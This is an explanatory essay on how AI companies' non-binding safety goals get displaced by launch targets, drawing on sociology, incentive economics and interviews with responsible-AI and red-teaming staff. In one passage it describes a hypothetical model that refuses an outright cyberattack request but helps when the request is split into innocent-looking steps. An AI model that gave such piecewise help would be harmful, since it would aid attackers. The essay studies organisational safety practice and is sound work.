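# How non-binding safety goals get displaced when safety teams sit inside product and deployment organisations

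## What is a non-binding safety goal, and when has it been displaced?

Goal displacement occurs when an organisation's stated aim gives way in practice to another aim, or to the procedures meant to serve it. Sociologists have studied it for more than a century in political parties, public agencies and schools, and more recently in companies that build artificial intelligence. Safety aims are especially vulnerable to it when nothing forces the organisation to keep them and when safety staff answer to the people responsible for releasing products.

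A hypothetical company has announced that it will release no new AI model until its risk team has checked whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The check takes six weeks, but the launch is in two. The risk team reports to the head of product, whose yearly appraisal depends on the launch date, and nobody outside the company can make her wait. She may delay the launch, but she may also shorten the check to fit the two weeks, release the model before the check is finished, or decide that a shorter test from last year satisfies the announcement. Each of these choices can look like ordinary management at the time, even if everyone involved cares about safety.

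A deployment target is a launch date, usage figure or revenue figure that managers use to judge a team that releases products. In this example it is the launch date. The deployment organisation, run here by the head of product, is the part of a company or agency responsible for building and releasing what it offers. The safety function, which includes the risk team, consists of the people and procedures responsible for finding and limiting harm, wherever they sit.

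### Aims that nobody can enforce

A safety goal is non-binding if decision-makers face no enforceable consequence when it is breached, wherever the goal came from. A pledge on a company's website is the obvious example. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) notes that scholars had already criticised published AI principles as toothless and vague. The study is based on 25 interviews, mostly with people who did ethics work at technology companies.

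An aim written into a charter, a statute or a company policy may be more binding. That depends on who could notice a breach, what that person could do about it, and whether the consequence would reach whoever made the decision. If the six-week check were company policy but the head of product could sign an exception, the policy would bind the engineers below her but not her. A charter clause that only the board can enforce is about as binding as the board wants it to be. A statutory duty with no regulator, no penalty and nobody entitled to sue also depends largely on the willingness of those it covers to comply.

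The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a public corporation that the US Congress set up in 1933, shows that an agency's leaders can decide which of its aims take priority even when all of them are set in law. According to *The First Prophet of Abundance*, an essay in Asterisk magazine, the founding Act covered the development of a whole river basin, from flood control and electrification to malaria and soil erosion, and placed the TVA outside every government department. Its three directors each wanted a different kind of agency. Their public quarrels led to a congressional investigation, so the TVA was accountable to Congress, but Congress was responding to the quarrels rather than to the neglect of any particular aim. David Lilienthal, the director who prevailed, then concentrated the agency on building dams.

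A company can also have a safety team without being bound by it. A doctoral student whom Ali and colleagues call Ayesha, who had worked at several technology firms, acknowledged that leaders must have given some support, or nobody would have formed the team. But the ethics staff lacked mandatory reviews for product teams, money and people for the work, and authority to order changes before a launch.

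### Party officials, rule-followers and a river authority

*Oligarchy*, a selection from Robert Michels's 1911 book *Political Parties*, is the oldest of the standard accounts of displacement. It asks why socialist parties founded on equality end up ruled by a few. Michels argued that ten thousand members cannot deliberate in one hall, so they send delegates. At first they control the delegates closely. Italian farm workers' leagues required a four-fifths majority to elect a chief, and a representative needed written authority, signed by every member, before he could negotiate over wages. As the work grows more complicated, the party needs people who know the law and can write a competent letter, so it trains them (Berlin had a party school from 1906). The paid officials who understand the work gradually stop consulting the members who don't, and Michels argued that by then the members control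 the party in name only.

The socialists' justification for the change matters most for goal displacement. They reasoned that because organisation was the only means to socialism, the organisation itself held the party's revolutionary content, and democracy should be given up where the two could not be reconciled. Critics have found Michels too deterministic, and the parties he studied had no products or launch dates. But the absence of a market makes the case more useful in one respect, because it suggests that displacement does not need commercial pressure and that a permanent staff with an organisation to maintain may be enough to cause it.

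The American sociologist Robert K. Merton moved the question from leaders to ordinary officials in his 1940 essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*. A bureaucracy needs its staff to behave predictably, so it rewards them for following the rules. Officials who build careers this way come to value the rules for their own sake, and keep applying them in situations they were not designed for, where following them defeats their purpose. Merton called this "displacement of goals". In the invented case, an example would be a risk team that fills in every field of its evaluation form, on time, for a model whose dangers the form does not cover.

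Philip Selznick, who took his doctorate under Merton, described another way goals get displaced. His book *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) shows how the TVA adapted its aims to powerful local interests, partly by giving them a say in its programmes, which he called cooptation. *TVA and grass roots* (2017), which reproduces the abstract of a later paper on the book, states that political pressure thwarted the agency's ideals. The Asterisk essay's account is consistent with this: the TVA built its dams with its own staff under its own chain of command, but worked through local institutions for parks, libraries and other side aims. This suggests that the aims most open to local bargaining were the ones the agency had already handed to local institutions.

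Fifty years after the book appeared, Selznick (2000), in *On Sustaining Research Agendas*, still warned against separating an organisation's means from its moral ends and against letting cooptation compromise too many of its goals. "Too many" implies that some compromise may be acceptable. An agency that never bargained with its neighbours might have built nothing, so a changed aim does not by itself prove that something went wrong.

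### Decoupling

A displaced goal often remains official policy. In their classic 1977 explanation, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations under outside pressure adopt formal structures that make them look legitimate, then shield their daily work from those structures. Organisation theorists call this gap between formal structure and daily work decoupling. Ali and colleagues give the example of a school principal who introduces a scheme for better teaching but rarely visits classrooms to see whether teachers follow it.

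Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012) that the familiar problem of policy–practice decoupling, in which people do not do what a policy requires, obscures a more common and more consequential one. They called it means–ends decoupling, in which people do what the policy requires but the outcome hardly changes. If the company in the invented case skips its check, that is policy–practice decoupling. If it runs all six weeks of a check that could never have detected the danger, that is means–ends decoupling, because an inspector will find the paperwork complete even though the public is no safer.

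Means–ends decoupling, in which an organisation carries out a policy that doesn't achieve its purpose, may spread because of demands for transparency. As Ali and colleagues summarise the argument, these demands have made ignoring a policy look like a moral failure, so organisations have reason to carry their policies out, but it is harder to see whether the policies work. This decoupling is therefore more likely where outcomes are hard to measure, where staff champion a cause that comes from outside, and where the organisation faces demands that follow different logics. The interviewers thought AI ethics was a likely place to find it. Bromley and Powell list harms beyond wasted effort: internal structures grow more complex, reform never ends, and organisations often divert resources from their core goals. Researchers on corporate social responsibility have taken up the point, and *How Companies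 Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) calls for asking what such programmes do for the environment and society, rather than whether companies carry them out.

### Four forms of displacement

An organisation can drop a goal outright, as the socialists Michels described did when they abandoned internal democracy and openly defended doing so. A company may instead drop a goal gradually, by rejecting one recommendation at a time. Ali and colleagues report that some product teams acknowledged a criticism and said they would not act on it. The same study cites a survey of algorithm auditors in which 80 per cent reported having made recommendations that were not implemented. One ignored recommendation in a career would be enough to include an auditor in that figure, so it does not show how often recommendations are ignored.

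Ranking the goal below deployment is quieter, because nobody has to reject anything. An interviewee called Sam, formerly of a large technology company, found her colleagues friendly to her suggestions. Their answer was "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Leaders set the launch dates, with an eye to investors' expectations, and product managers decided what the team had time for. Often they called in the responsible-AI staff only after engineers had trained the model, when a serious objection could no longer be cheap. The goal stays in the company's principles and loses whenever it competes for a week in the schedule. (Economists have models of incentives that account for this tilt even among people who want both things.)

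A procedure can also replace the goal. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director, Siva, who had never consulted his company's fairness team. He saw no need to, because each team had its own standards and launches went through review and had metrics. Academics had criticised the company, including his part of it, several times for racial bias in its algorithms, but he said such problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Elsewhere in the study, engineers who received a toolkit for measuring fairness across demographic groups asked whether they had to score 80 per cent or 85. Often there was no set threshold. Their question was reasonable, since without a threshold nobody knows when the work is done. But a team that gets a number will aim for it, and may never return to the question of whether the model treats people fairly.

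Finally, people can redefine a goal until they have met it. Lilienthal's 1944 book about the TVA, *Democracy on the March*, presented the agency as an exercise in popular participation. In Asterisk's judgement, he was presenting self-serving compromises and political deals as if they had followed from principle. Ethics staff can do a milder and more sympathetic version of this. One of them, Kate, told Ali and colleagues that she very rarely uses the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offers to help them make a better product. This wins cooperation but narrows the aim, because some harms fall on people who never use the product, and removing those harms does not improve it for its users.

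All of these company examples come from one small study with an obvious selection problem. The interviewers contacted over 150 people, many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, and some of those who agreed came through referrals. The interviews are good evidence of how displacement happens, but not of how often it happens.

### Telling displacement from justified revision

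Organisations also change their aims for good reasons, so a useful definition of displacement should not include every change. A safety goal can be considered displaced when the organisation had stated it, it conflicted with a deployment target, and the target took priority without new evidence about the risk or the safeguards.

Suppose the risk team finds a newer method that gives an equally reliable answer in ten days. If the company uses it instead of the six-week check and launches on time, it has revised the goal. It has also revised the goal if it launches after engineers have removed the dangerous capability and shown that it is gone. If the head of product releases the model because the launch date has arrived, she has displaced the goal, even if the model turns out to be harmless. To count as revision, the decision must rest on evidence the company already has. A reassuring result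 a month later shows that the company was lucky or that the goal was stricter than necessary, but nobody knew that when she decided.

A rival's launch is harder to classify. Managers may argue that once a comparable model is on the market, holding theirs back protects nobody. That argument is about the effect of delay, not about what their own model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Under the test, the goal has therefore been displaced, unless the company made it conditional on rivals' conduct from the start. Companies in a competitive industry can nearly always cite a rival's launch, so a safety goal that yields to one constrains them very little. Someone who cares only about total risk to the public will still find the test too strict, with some justification.

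Much also depends on who bears the burden of proof before a launch, those who say it is safe or those who say it is not. James, an intern at a company that depended on user engagement, told Ali and colleagues that his job was to find evidence that slowing the platform down would lose the company less money than not slowing it down. He saw no such evidence while he was there, and the company continued to prioritise engagement. When only the safety side has to provide proof, and the proof has to meet that standard, a lack of new evidence will usually favour the launch.

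The test cannot detect every displacement. It needs a conflict between goals, and some organisations have not faced one. In the dry spring of 1942, the TVA's reservoirs threatened to breed malarial mosquitoes, and draining them would have cut wartime electricity. Lilienthal described a triumph of shared purpose, in which entomologists sent daily reports on larvae and engineers raised or lowered the water whenever conditions allowed. Asterisk gives reason to treat his account with caution, but even if it is accurate, the episode doesn't show which aim would have taken priority, because the power kept flowing, malaria stayed in check and nobody had to choose. A company that has never delayed a launch for safety may likewise never have needed to, or, like Siva's, may never have asked the people who could have told it whether a delay was needed. The test also misses means–ends decoupling, because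 a useless check that finishes on time creates no conflict. When applied to single decisions, it can also miss what sociologists call normalisation of deviance, a slow slide in which each departure from the standard looks acceptable because the last one did no harm.

### Where a safety team can sit

What happens to the six-week check depends partly on the risk team's reporting line, meaning the chain of managers who set its budget, appraise its staff and can overrule it. An embedded team reports through the deployment organisation, as in the invented case. An independent team reports to the top of the company without going through the people who ship. Other safety functions, such as regulators and external auditors, sit outside the company, so no manager inside it appraises their staff, although an auditor the company hires still depends on it for access and for the next contract.

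A team's name and its place on the organisation chart are a poor guide to whether it is independent of the deployment organisation. Some of the companies in the study by Ali and colleagues had dedicated responsible-AI teams, while other interviewees worked in trust-and-safety or civic-integrity groups. When nobody had set aside money for ethics work, such as relabelling a flawed dataset, staff sometimes had to persuade product teams to pay for it out of project budgets. Even a dedicated team in that position depends on the deployment organisation.

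Placement is also separate from stop authority, which is the formal power to delay or halt a release, held by someone the launching managers cannot overrule. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker at a large technology company, recalled that sometimes no vice-president would speak up for a team that stood in the way of a launch. If the risk team no longer reported to the head of product, it would not have to ask its own boss to miss her target. The dispute would instead go to the chief executive, who has investors waiting for the same launch and may make the same decision she would have. An outside evaluator could publish its doubts if its contract allowed, but without stop authority it could not hold the model back for the remaining four weeks.

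## Why do deployment targets win even when people want both?

The head of product in the invented company may care about safety as much as her risk team does, and so may the chief executive. Several theories explain why the launch date can still take priority over the six-week check, without assuming that anyone is lying about what they want. Most of them start from the fact that everyone can see whether the model came out on the promised day, but it is very hard to see how much danger the check removed.

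### What managers can count

Warner and Havens (1968), in *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals*, linked displacement to goals that are hard to pin down. Staff who are told to make a product "safe" can't tell from that instruction what to do, and their manager can't tell whether they have done it, so they look for something they can measure. They can measure progress against a launch date from the start. They can measure safety only after somebody picks a substitute for it, such as the number of tests completed, and people can then pursue the substitute instead.

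Rewards make this worse. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of his 1975 article, argued that people find out what their organisation rewards and then do it, or pretend to, often neglecting everything else. One of his cases is an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and complaint letters. Policyholders complained when the company paid too little, but often kept quiet when it paid too much. Doctors' statements often left it unclear which of two operations had taken place, but employees who wrote to ask risked missing their target for the share of claims paid within two days. New staff soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

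Overpayment could happen without anyone wanting it, because the staff had a speed target and an accuracy measure that mostly caught one kind of mistake. A launch team is in a similar position if its managers hear about every late release but rarely about a risk the team failed to check. Kerr's list of common follies includes companies that hope for total quality but reward "shipping on schedule, even with defects".

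Rewards can also favour caution, depending on which mistakes hurt the person who makes them. Kerr argues that doctors are more willing to call a healthy person sick than to call a sick person healthy, because missing an illness can bring guilt, embarrassment and a malpractice suit, while treating a healthy patient brings in income. By the same reasoning, we would expect product managers to check too much if they had as much to fear from missing a danger as doctors do.

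Kerr's cases are illustrations that he chose because they fit his argument. He also accepts that some employees do good work that nobody rewards, but he argues that their manager can't take credit for it and shouldn't count on it.

### Two tasks and one worker

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled this problem mathematically in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Economists call the person who delegates work the principal and the person who does it the agent. In older models the agent had one task. A stronger reward produced more effort, and its main drawback was that the agent's pay then depended partly on luck. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model the agent has several tasks, so rewarding one also draws attention away from the others.

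Their leading example is a teacher who can teach basic skills, which a test can measure, and higher-order thinking, which it can't. The school can pay for test results only. Under their assumptions, the best reward per unit of measured performance is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂

Here B₁ is the value to the school of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on higher-order thinking. C₁₂ is how much harder extra effort on one becomes when the teacher does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how much harder extra effort on higher-order thinking becomes as the teacher does more of it. If the two kinds of teaching compete for the teacher's energy, C₁₂ is positive and the school should weaken the reward for test results. If they compete strongly enough, it should offer no such reward, even though it values good results and can measure them perfectly.

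A simplified example, without luck or any dislike of risk, shows the mechanism in numbers. A worker chooses an amount of deployment effort d and an amount of safety effort s, neither of which can be less than zero. Her effort costs her

(d² + s²)/2 + g·d·s

where g measures how much the two tasks get in each other's way. She gains b_d for each unit of deployment effort and b_s for each unit of safety effort. She adds effort to each task until the last bit costs her as much as it brings, which means that b_d = d + g·s and b_s = s + g·d. Solving these two equations gives

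s = (b_s − g·b_d)/(1 − g²)

d = (b_d − g·b_s)/(1 − g²)

as long as neither answer is negative. Now set g at 0.5, keep the reward for safety at 0.4, and raise only the reward for deployment.

| Reward for deployment (b_d) | Reward for safety (b_s) | Deployment effort (d) | Safety effort (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |

Safety effort falls from 0.4 to zero although the reward for it never changed. That reward could be the satisfaction a conscientious engineer gets from careful work, rather than money. She would then care about safety exactly as much in the last row as in the first, but she has stopped doing safety work because each hour of it now means giving up more deployment rewards. A colleague who looked only at her behaviour might conclude that her values had changed.

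To bring safety effort back to 0.4 while the deployment reward stays at 0.8, her manager would have to raise the safety reward to 0.7. He can do that only if he can measure safety effort. Otherwise he would have to lower the deployment reward, which may be hard at a company whose investors are waiting for a launch.

The result depends heavily on g. If the tasks don't interfere with each other, g is zero and safety effort stays at 0.4 whatever the company pays for deployment. If work on one task makes the other easier, g is negative and the effect reverses. With g at −0.5, the same rise in the deployment reward increases safety effort from about 0.67 to about 1.07. Some safety work plausibly makes deployment work easier in this way, such as tests that find ordinary bugs along with dangerous behaviour. But in the last two weeks before a launch, an engineer who spends an hour on one task usually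 takes it from another, so g is probably positive when the conflict matters most.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also studied a more extreme case, in which the agent cares only about her total effort, not how she divides it. Any reward for the measured task, however small, then draws all her effort away from the unmeasured one. They assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so she still does some work on a fixed wage, and she is willing to divide it as her employer likes. Employers therefore have a reason to pay flat salaries even when they could measure part of the job very well.

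Home remodelling contracts rarely reward a builder for finishing on time, although delays are common and can be miserable for the owner. Contracts for commercial buildings often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom's explanation is that commercial buyers can specify and check quality, while a homeowner with a deadline clause might get a punctual builder who neglects the details. (Another possible reason they mention is that homeowners keep changing the design, which would void the clause.) By the same reasoning, a company that can't check safety well should be careful about tying anyone's pay to a launch date.

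### Giving safety to a specialist

Suppose the company instead hires a safety specialist and pays her nothing for deployment (b_d = 0). She puts no effort into deployment and chooses s = 0.4. A deployment specialist, rewarded 0.8 for deployment and nothing for safety, chooses d = 0.8. Together they match the highest safety effort and the highest deployment effort in the table.

Holmstrom and Milgrom reached a similar conclusion in a more general model with two workers and many small tasks. They found that the employer should make one worker responsible for each task, giving the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker and the hardest to the other. It can then tie the first worker's pay closely to results, because he has no hard-to-measure tasks to neglect. But they warned that some tasks can't be separated, since a worker paid by the piece may always be able to work faster by giving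 less attention to detail. The same is true of much of safety engineering. A specialist can test a finished AI model, but the engineers who choose its training data and write its code make many of the decisions that determine how safe it is.

In Balmaceda's model (*Job Design and Incentives*, 2011), firms narrow jobs to stop workers from concentrating on whatever pays best, but they have less reason to do so when workers have moral standards of their own. Firms in the model also have less reason to narrow jobs as tasks become closer substitutes, contrary to Holmstrom and Milgrom's result.

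Hoppe and Kusterer (2011), in *Conflicting Tasks and Moral Hazard*, tested part of the theory in a laboratory. In the underlying story, a merchant has two competing products, and promoting one makes the other less likely to sell. The merchant can hire one sales representative for both products or one for each. Kusterer (2014), in *Incentive provision with multiple tasks and multiple agents*, reports that 474 people took part and that the experimenters varied whether there were one or two agents and whether the tasks conflicted. When the tasks conflicted and one agent had both, agents put effort into both significantly less often than in the other three conditions.

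This supports the basic mechanism, but the merchants in that condition did better than the theory predicted. Many of the single agents worked on both tasks anyway, apparently to repay generous wage offers, and when tasks conflicted, merchants earned slightly more on average with one agent than with two. So goodwill can offset some of the problem, at least in a short experiment with modest stakes. The experiment did not test whether that goodwill would last through a year of product launches.

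The worked example also leaves out most of what makes safety work difficult. It equates effort with results, but six weeks of diligent searching may find nothing. It includes no uncertainty about the danger and treats the rewards as fixed, although the people who set them answer to investors and boards.

The example's most serious omission is whether anyone acts on the specialist's findings. Her 0.4 units of effort count as safety straight away, but in a company that effort produces a report, which may go to a manager whose own reward for deployment is 0.8. Reading the report carefully and ordering a fix would take time away from the launch. This is itself a kind of safety effort, so the manager faces the same trade-off as the single worker in the table. If the manager ignores the report, the company has paid for safety work and released the same product it would have released without that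 work.

### One investigator or two advocates

Someone also has to gather the evidence for a launch decision. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) explains why it can be a mistake to ask one impartial person to gather evidence on both sides. In the model, a decision-maker can leave things as they are or move in one of two opposite directions. Evidence may exist for either direction, and finding it takes effort that she can't observe. She can reward investigators only according to the decision she makes. She leaves things as they are if evidence turns up on both sides, because it cancels out, or if nobody finds any.

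This creates a problem with a single investigator. She can't reward him for a decision to change nothing, because he could earn that reward without searching, so she has to reward him when she makes a change. Suppose each search has a 40 per cent chance of finding evidence. If he searches on one side only, he has a 40 per cent chance of a reward. If he searches on both, he is rewarded only if he finds evidence on exactly one side, and the chance of that is 48 per cent. The second search adds only 8 percentage points because its evidence may cancel what he found in the first. If each search had a 50 per cent chance, the second would add nothing.

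With two advocates, each earns a reward only if her own cause wins. An advocate who doesn't search can't win. If both search, each wins 24 per cent of the time, when she finds something and her opponent doesn't. Searching therefore raises her chance of a reward by three times as much as the extra search raised the single investigator's, so the decision-maker can get both searches done with a smaller reward per success. The decision-maker also knows which way each advocate is biased and hears from both.

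In the invented company, an evaluator is in the single investigator's position if she has to both make the case for a launch and look for reasons against it. Once she has good evidence that the model is useful and works well, looking further for dangers can only weaken her case. Her search can be poor even if she hides nothing, because she can stop early. *Advocates* therefore gives a reason to have people whose whole job is to find problems, even if their colleagues think them one-sided. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the Bulletin of Economic Research, extends the result to contracts that also pay for the information itself, and still finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

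But the argument assumes a decision-maker with no stake in the answer and advocates who are roughly equal. Kusterer's thesis includes a model, written with Achim Wambach and Florian Gössl, of what happens when the advocates are unequal. Two firms want to merge and search for evidence in favour, while a regulator searches for evidence against. The firms stand to gain far more from winning than the regulator's officials do. If the gap is large enough, the regulator may not search at all, since the firms will search on every question, and the judge then has only one side's evidence. Limiting the number of questions on which the judge accepts evidence can get the regulator to search again, and can lead to better decisions.

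A small safety team that opposes a product division with a year's revenue at stake may be in the same position as the regulator. In *Advocates*, nothing changes unless somebody finds a reason to change it, but a company with a launch date often leaves the burden of proof with those who want to wait.

### Goals in turn, and goals that come second

An organisation can also put off choosing between its goals. Richard Cyert and James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that a firm is a coalition of people who want different things and never fully settle their differences. They live with the conflict partly by attending to different goals at different times. A factory's managers may make long runs of one product after complaints about costs, then interrupt those runs for special orders after complaints from customers, without ever having to decide how much extra cost customer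 satisfaction is worth.

Managers can often deal with one goal at a time, because they can correct in the autumn what they neglected in the spring. A developer can treat some safety problems the same way, by releasing a model now and improving its safeguards next month. It can't do so if the harm is irreversible or if it has already let the public download the model. The order in which goals get attention also matters. A launch has a set date, but a neglected danger may not become urgent until after an accident. Managers who attend to whatever is most pressing can sincerely intend to deal with safety next and still put it off through several launches.

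*Too Many Things to Do* (Biber, 2009) applies the economics of multiple tasks to US government agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, has to encourage air transport and keep it safe, and the Food and Drug Administration has to approve good drugs quickly and keep bad ones off the market. Biber argues that agencies will neglect a goal if it conflicts with their main goal and is hard to measure, even if their officials want the same things as Congress and no industry has captured them. Congress can't be sure what the officials want, so it has to judge them by the results it can see.

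Biber gives several reasons why an agency in this position often doesn't try to measure the neglected goal better. Some goals, such as the beauty of a landscape, are matters of judgement, and others cost too much to track. In the 1980s, one researcher estimated that tracking the yearly numbers of one important bird species in one national forest could cost more than a million dollars a year. Agencies also pay less than private employers and can offer few bonuses, so they attract staff with a clear mission, and people who joined for that mission may have little interest in measuring something else. The neglected goal therefore stays hard to measure, which gives the agency a reason to keep neglecting it.

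His main case is the US Forest Service. Congress originally gave it the job of protecting watersheds and producing timber. Laws passed in 1960 and 1976 added wildlife, recreation, scenery and other aims, but the Service kept raising timber production through the late 1970s and the 1980s. Biologists began to warn in the 1970s that logging in old forests threatened the spotted owl, but the Service was slow to collect information about the bird. In a 1990 survey, its employees described it as heavily focused on timber.

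Measurement wasn't the only cause. As Biber acknowledges, President Reagan and the congressional committees that controlled the budget were also pressing for more timber, so the Service may partly have been doing what they wanted. That makes the case weaker evidence that people neglect goals they sincerely want to meet. It is still useful evidence that adding a goal to the statute may change little while the budget still rewards something else.

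### Responsible employees in an irresponsible company

The theories so far concern people who already have their jobs, but *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an essay about AI companies, looks at who gets those jobs. It describes a hypothetical company that must either accept a 10 per cent chance of destroying the world or lose a fifth of its market share for certain. A company that followed only its financial interests would take the gamble, because the end of the world is no worse financially than bankruptcy. The essay then considers how a company could act this way even if nearly all its employees would rather lose the market share.

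Deployment targets can win through hiring. Suppose the true risk is 10 per cent but people's estimates of it vary widely. If the company mostly hires people who think the risk is small, its staff will sincerely believe it is acceptable without anyone having to persuade them. People may also join teams that share their beliefs and rarely talk to the others. Promotions and budgets can have a similar effect. If the company promotes people who help it earn money and funds teams according to how much they contribute, its safety team may keep its name and good intentions but lose people and influence. An employee who objects can expect the company to replace her with someone who won't, so objecting alone may seem pointless even if many of her colleagues agree with her.

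None of this requires a conspiracy, since most companies promote useful people and give money to productive teams. But the author offers these mechanisms as possibilities, calls the list an "existence proof", and allows that the overall effect inside real companies might even be to encourage responsible behaviour.

A commenter who works at OpenAI agreed with some of the list and doubted the rest. They thought selective hiring was very real, because many people who worry about extinction refuse to join. They thought compartmentalising information so that nobody sees the whole danger was probably not a major factor so far, because it hasn't happened often and, when it has, it hasn't determined whether many people were worried. They said employees rarely get fired for their worries, and those who leave over them mostly do so because they feel sidelined. They also said that alignment research,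 which aims to make AI systems behave as intended, gets a large boost if it improves the model's abilities or prevents an embarrassing failure in the current product.

That observation fits the worked example, because g is negative for safety work that helps deployment. It suggests that a company can do plenty of safety research and still neglect the kinds that only slow it down. However, this is one employee's impression of one company.

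Another commenter questioned whether employees would prefer their company to hold back. Many may believe that its bankruptcy would only hand power to less careful rivals, and the commenter wasn't sure they were wrong. It was worrying, though, that people at several competing companies all seemed to believe their own employer was more careful than its rivals, since they can't all be right.

### What would count against these theories

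Researchers could test the multitask model inside a single company. If the model is right, when managers raise the stakes of a launch and change nothing else, the same people should do less safety work, and the fall should be largest in work that is hard to measure and doesn't improve the product. If safety effort held steady or rose instead, safety and deployment would not be competing as they do in the model. If managers cut well-measured safety work as readily as work that nobody can measure, measurement would not explain why safety loses out, and it would make more sense to look at who has the power to decide.

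Another test is to compare safety specialists with colleagues who also have launch targets. The specialists should do more safety work. If they do, but the company still releases the same products on the same dates, then the main obstacle is getting anyone to act on their findings, rather than a lack of effort. *Advocates* implies that people whose job is to find problems will find more of them than impartial evaluators with the same skills and time. If the impartial evaluators found as many, that would count against Dewatripont and Tirole's argument.

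If Cyert and March are right about attention, spending on safety should rise after an accident or a scandal and then gradually fall back. Steady spending through quiet years would be evidence against them. If the argument about hiring is right, staff at AI companies should estimate the risks to be lower than equally well-informed outsiders do. If the two groups' estimates matched, the companies' conduct would need another explanation, such as how hard it is for an employee to object alone.

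Such tests are useful only if researchers identify the rewards before they look at the behaviour. Almost anything can count as a reward, including praise, status and a clear conscience, so someone who sees a team neglect safety can always claim that its rewards must have favoured deployment. Statistical studies of agencies with several goals partly avoid this problem by comparing many organisations on the same measures.

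It is also hard to tell honest neglect from bad faith, because both can lead to the same launch date. Kerr included hypocrisy among his causes of bad reward systems, since some managers who say they hope for B are happy with the A they reward. The difference may show only when someone points out the problem. Managers who really want both aims should be willing to change a bonus scheme once they learn that it is crowding out safety work. If they understand the effect and could easily change the scheme but leave it as it is, it is much harder to believe that they wanted both.

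## How does a safety goal lose ground inside a technology company?

Suppose that two weeks before launch, the invented company's risk team finds a problem with the new model. It refuses to help with a cyberattack when a user asks outright, but gives useful help if the user splits the request into small, innocent-looking steps. The company's response will depend on a series of ordinary decisions. Researchers have asked more than ninety people, most of whom do this kind of work, how such decisions usually go.

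### Who the researchers talked to

Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people working on "responsible AI", a loose name for efforts to keep AI products fair, accountable and safe. Ali and colleagues conducted 25 interviews and, in 2022, spent about 40 hours observing public talks, conferences and webinars, where launch decisions are not made. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 engineers, product managers and researchers who had worked on AI ethics at eight companies. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China involved in red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking an AI system to find out what harm it can do.

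These are small samples of people who chose to take part. Confidentiality agreements kept many others from talking to Ali and colleagues, and four who did take part refused to be recorded. Those who stayed silent may have had the worst stories or nothing to complain about, so it is hard to say which way this biases the results. The interviews also cover mostly one side of each dispute. Only four of the 25 participants in Ali and colleagues' study worked in machine learning without a responsible-AI role, and the product managers Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed were working on ethics. The Chinese participants were 26 years old on average, more than half had less than a year's experience of red teaming, and five were university researchers.

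Except for the Chinese study, this evidence describes companies as they were in 2023 or earlier. Most of the interviewees worked on bias, toxic output and misinformation, and few on the dangerous capabilities that worry today's leading developers. Their accounts are best read as recent history and as a guide to where a finding can be held up inside a company.

### Late, and with little access

Product teams often ask for advice only after engineers have trained the model, when they can do little except patch it or wait. Gabriel, who had a background in philosophy and did ethics work at a large company, told Ali and colleagues that product teams were annoyed because major suggestions came so late. He thought early contact would remove most of the anger and wondered why teams left ethics review until the end.

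Ahlawat and colleagues report that safety goals lose ground partly because product teams, which plan in periods of two weeks to three months, keep postponing any safety work that isn't among their goals for the period. Safety staff can't always plan around them, because some companies keep release dates secret even from their own staff. Some safety staff also lack access to the product. One applied scientist's team could not test the version that customers would use, so it had to write its own scripts to collect the product's output.

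The red teamers in China had the same problem with timing. Eleven of them told Ren and colleagues that testing began after developers had built the software, and four said it began just before public release. A serious finding at that stage may concern the design of the whole system. One team testing weather-prediction software found a way to get into the system and pause the sensors. Managers had liked the team's earlier work, which got the system to produce fake disaster reports, because they thought the reports might attract attention on social media. Once they understood the new finding, they ordered the team to stop, and the engineers defending the system could not fix the flaw. Another red teamer said that by the fifth day of a test, his boss was hinting that the defenders ought to win.

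Safety staff also learn to ask for less. One person in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues expected product teams to call at the last minute, and so focused on fixes that engineers could still add then and spent little time on more thorough ones, such as collecting new data. In such cases the safety goal has already shrunk, even though nobody on the product side has refused anything.

### A danger that has to fit the metrics

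The risk team now has to explain to people working towards a metric why its finding matters. Many technology companies have a "North Star" metric, such as revenue or monthly users, that every team is supposed to help improve. Dave, who worked in trust and safety, told Ali and colleagues he was advised early on that getting the chief executive to make ethics or fairness one of those metrics would change everything. Without that, he had to reassure product teams that his suggestions wouldn't make their models less accurate. He heard this worry often, but in his experience the suggestions didn't reduce accuracy.

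Risks are hard to express in these terms, and so is success in preventing harm. If engineers fix a weakness in the model and no attack follows, nobody can show that the fix prevented one, so the safety team will find it harder to defend its budget next year.

Ahlawat and colleagues found three arguments that did work. The strongest was that the law required something. One interviewee said that a single lawyer saying so would override any amount of disagreement from executives. The second was product quality, since customers avoid a chatbot that invents facts or insults them. The third was the need to respond to a public crisis. During a crisis, ethics staff briefly had far more say over the product than usual, and some turned an emergency fix into a lasting project.

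Problems that fit none of these arguments rarely got attention. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get such work done if it addressed no near-term legal risk and clearly hurt the product. An engineer wanted to promote better local civic content on a social network, but the product team saw too little of that content for it to affect the team's main goals. Someone whose team had moved from explaining AI decisions to legal compliance felt they were now doing the right thing for the company rather than for the people who would use its products. The study calls the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, a first version with just enough features to release.

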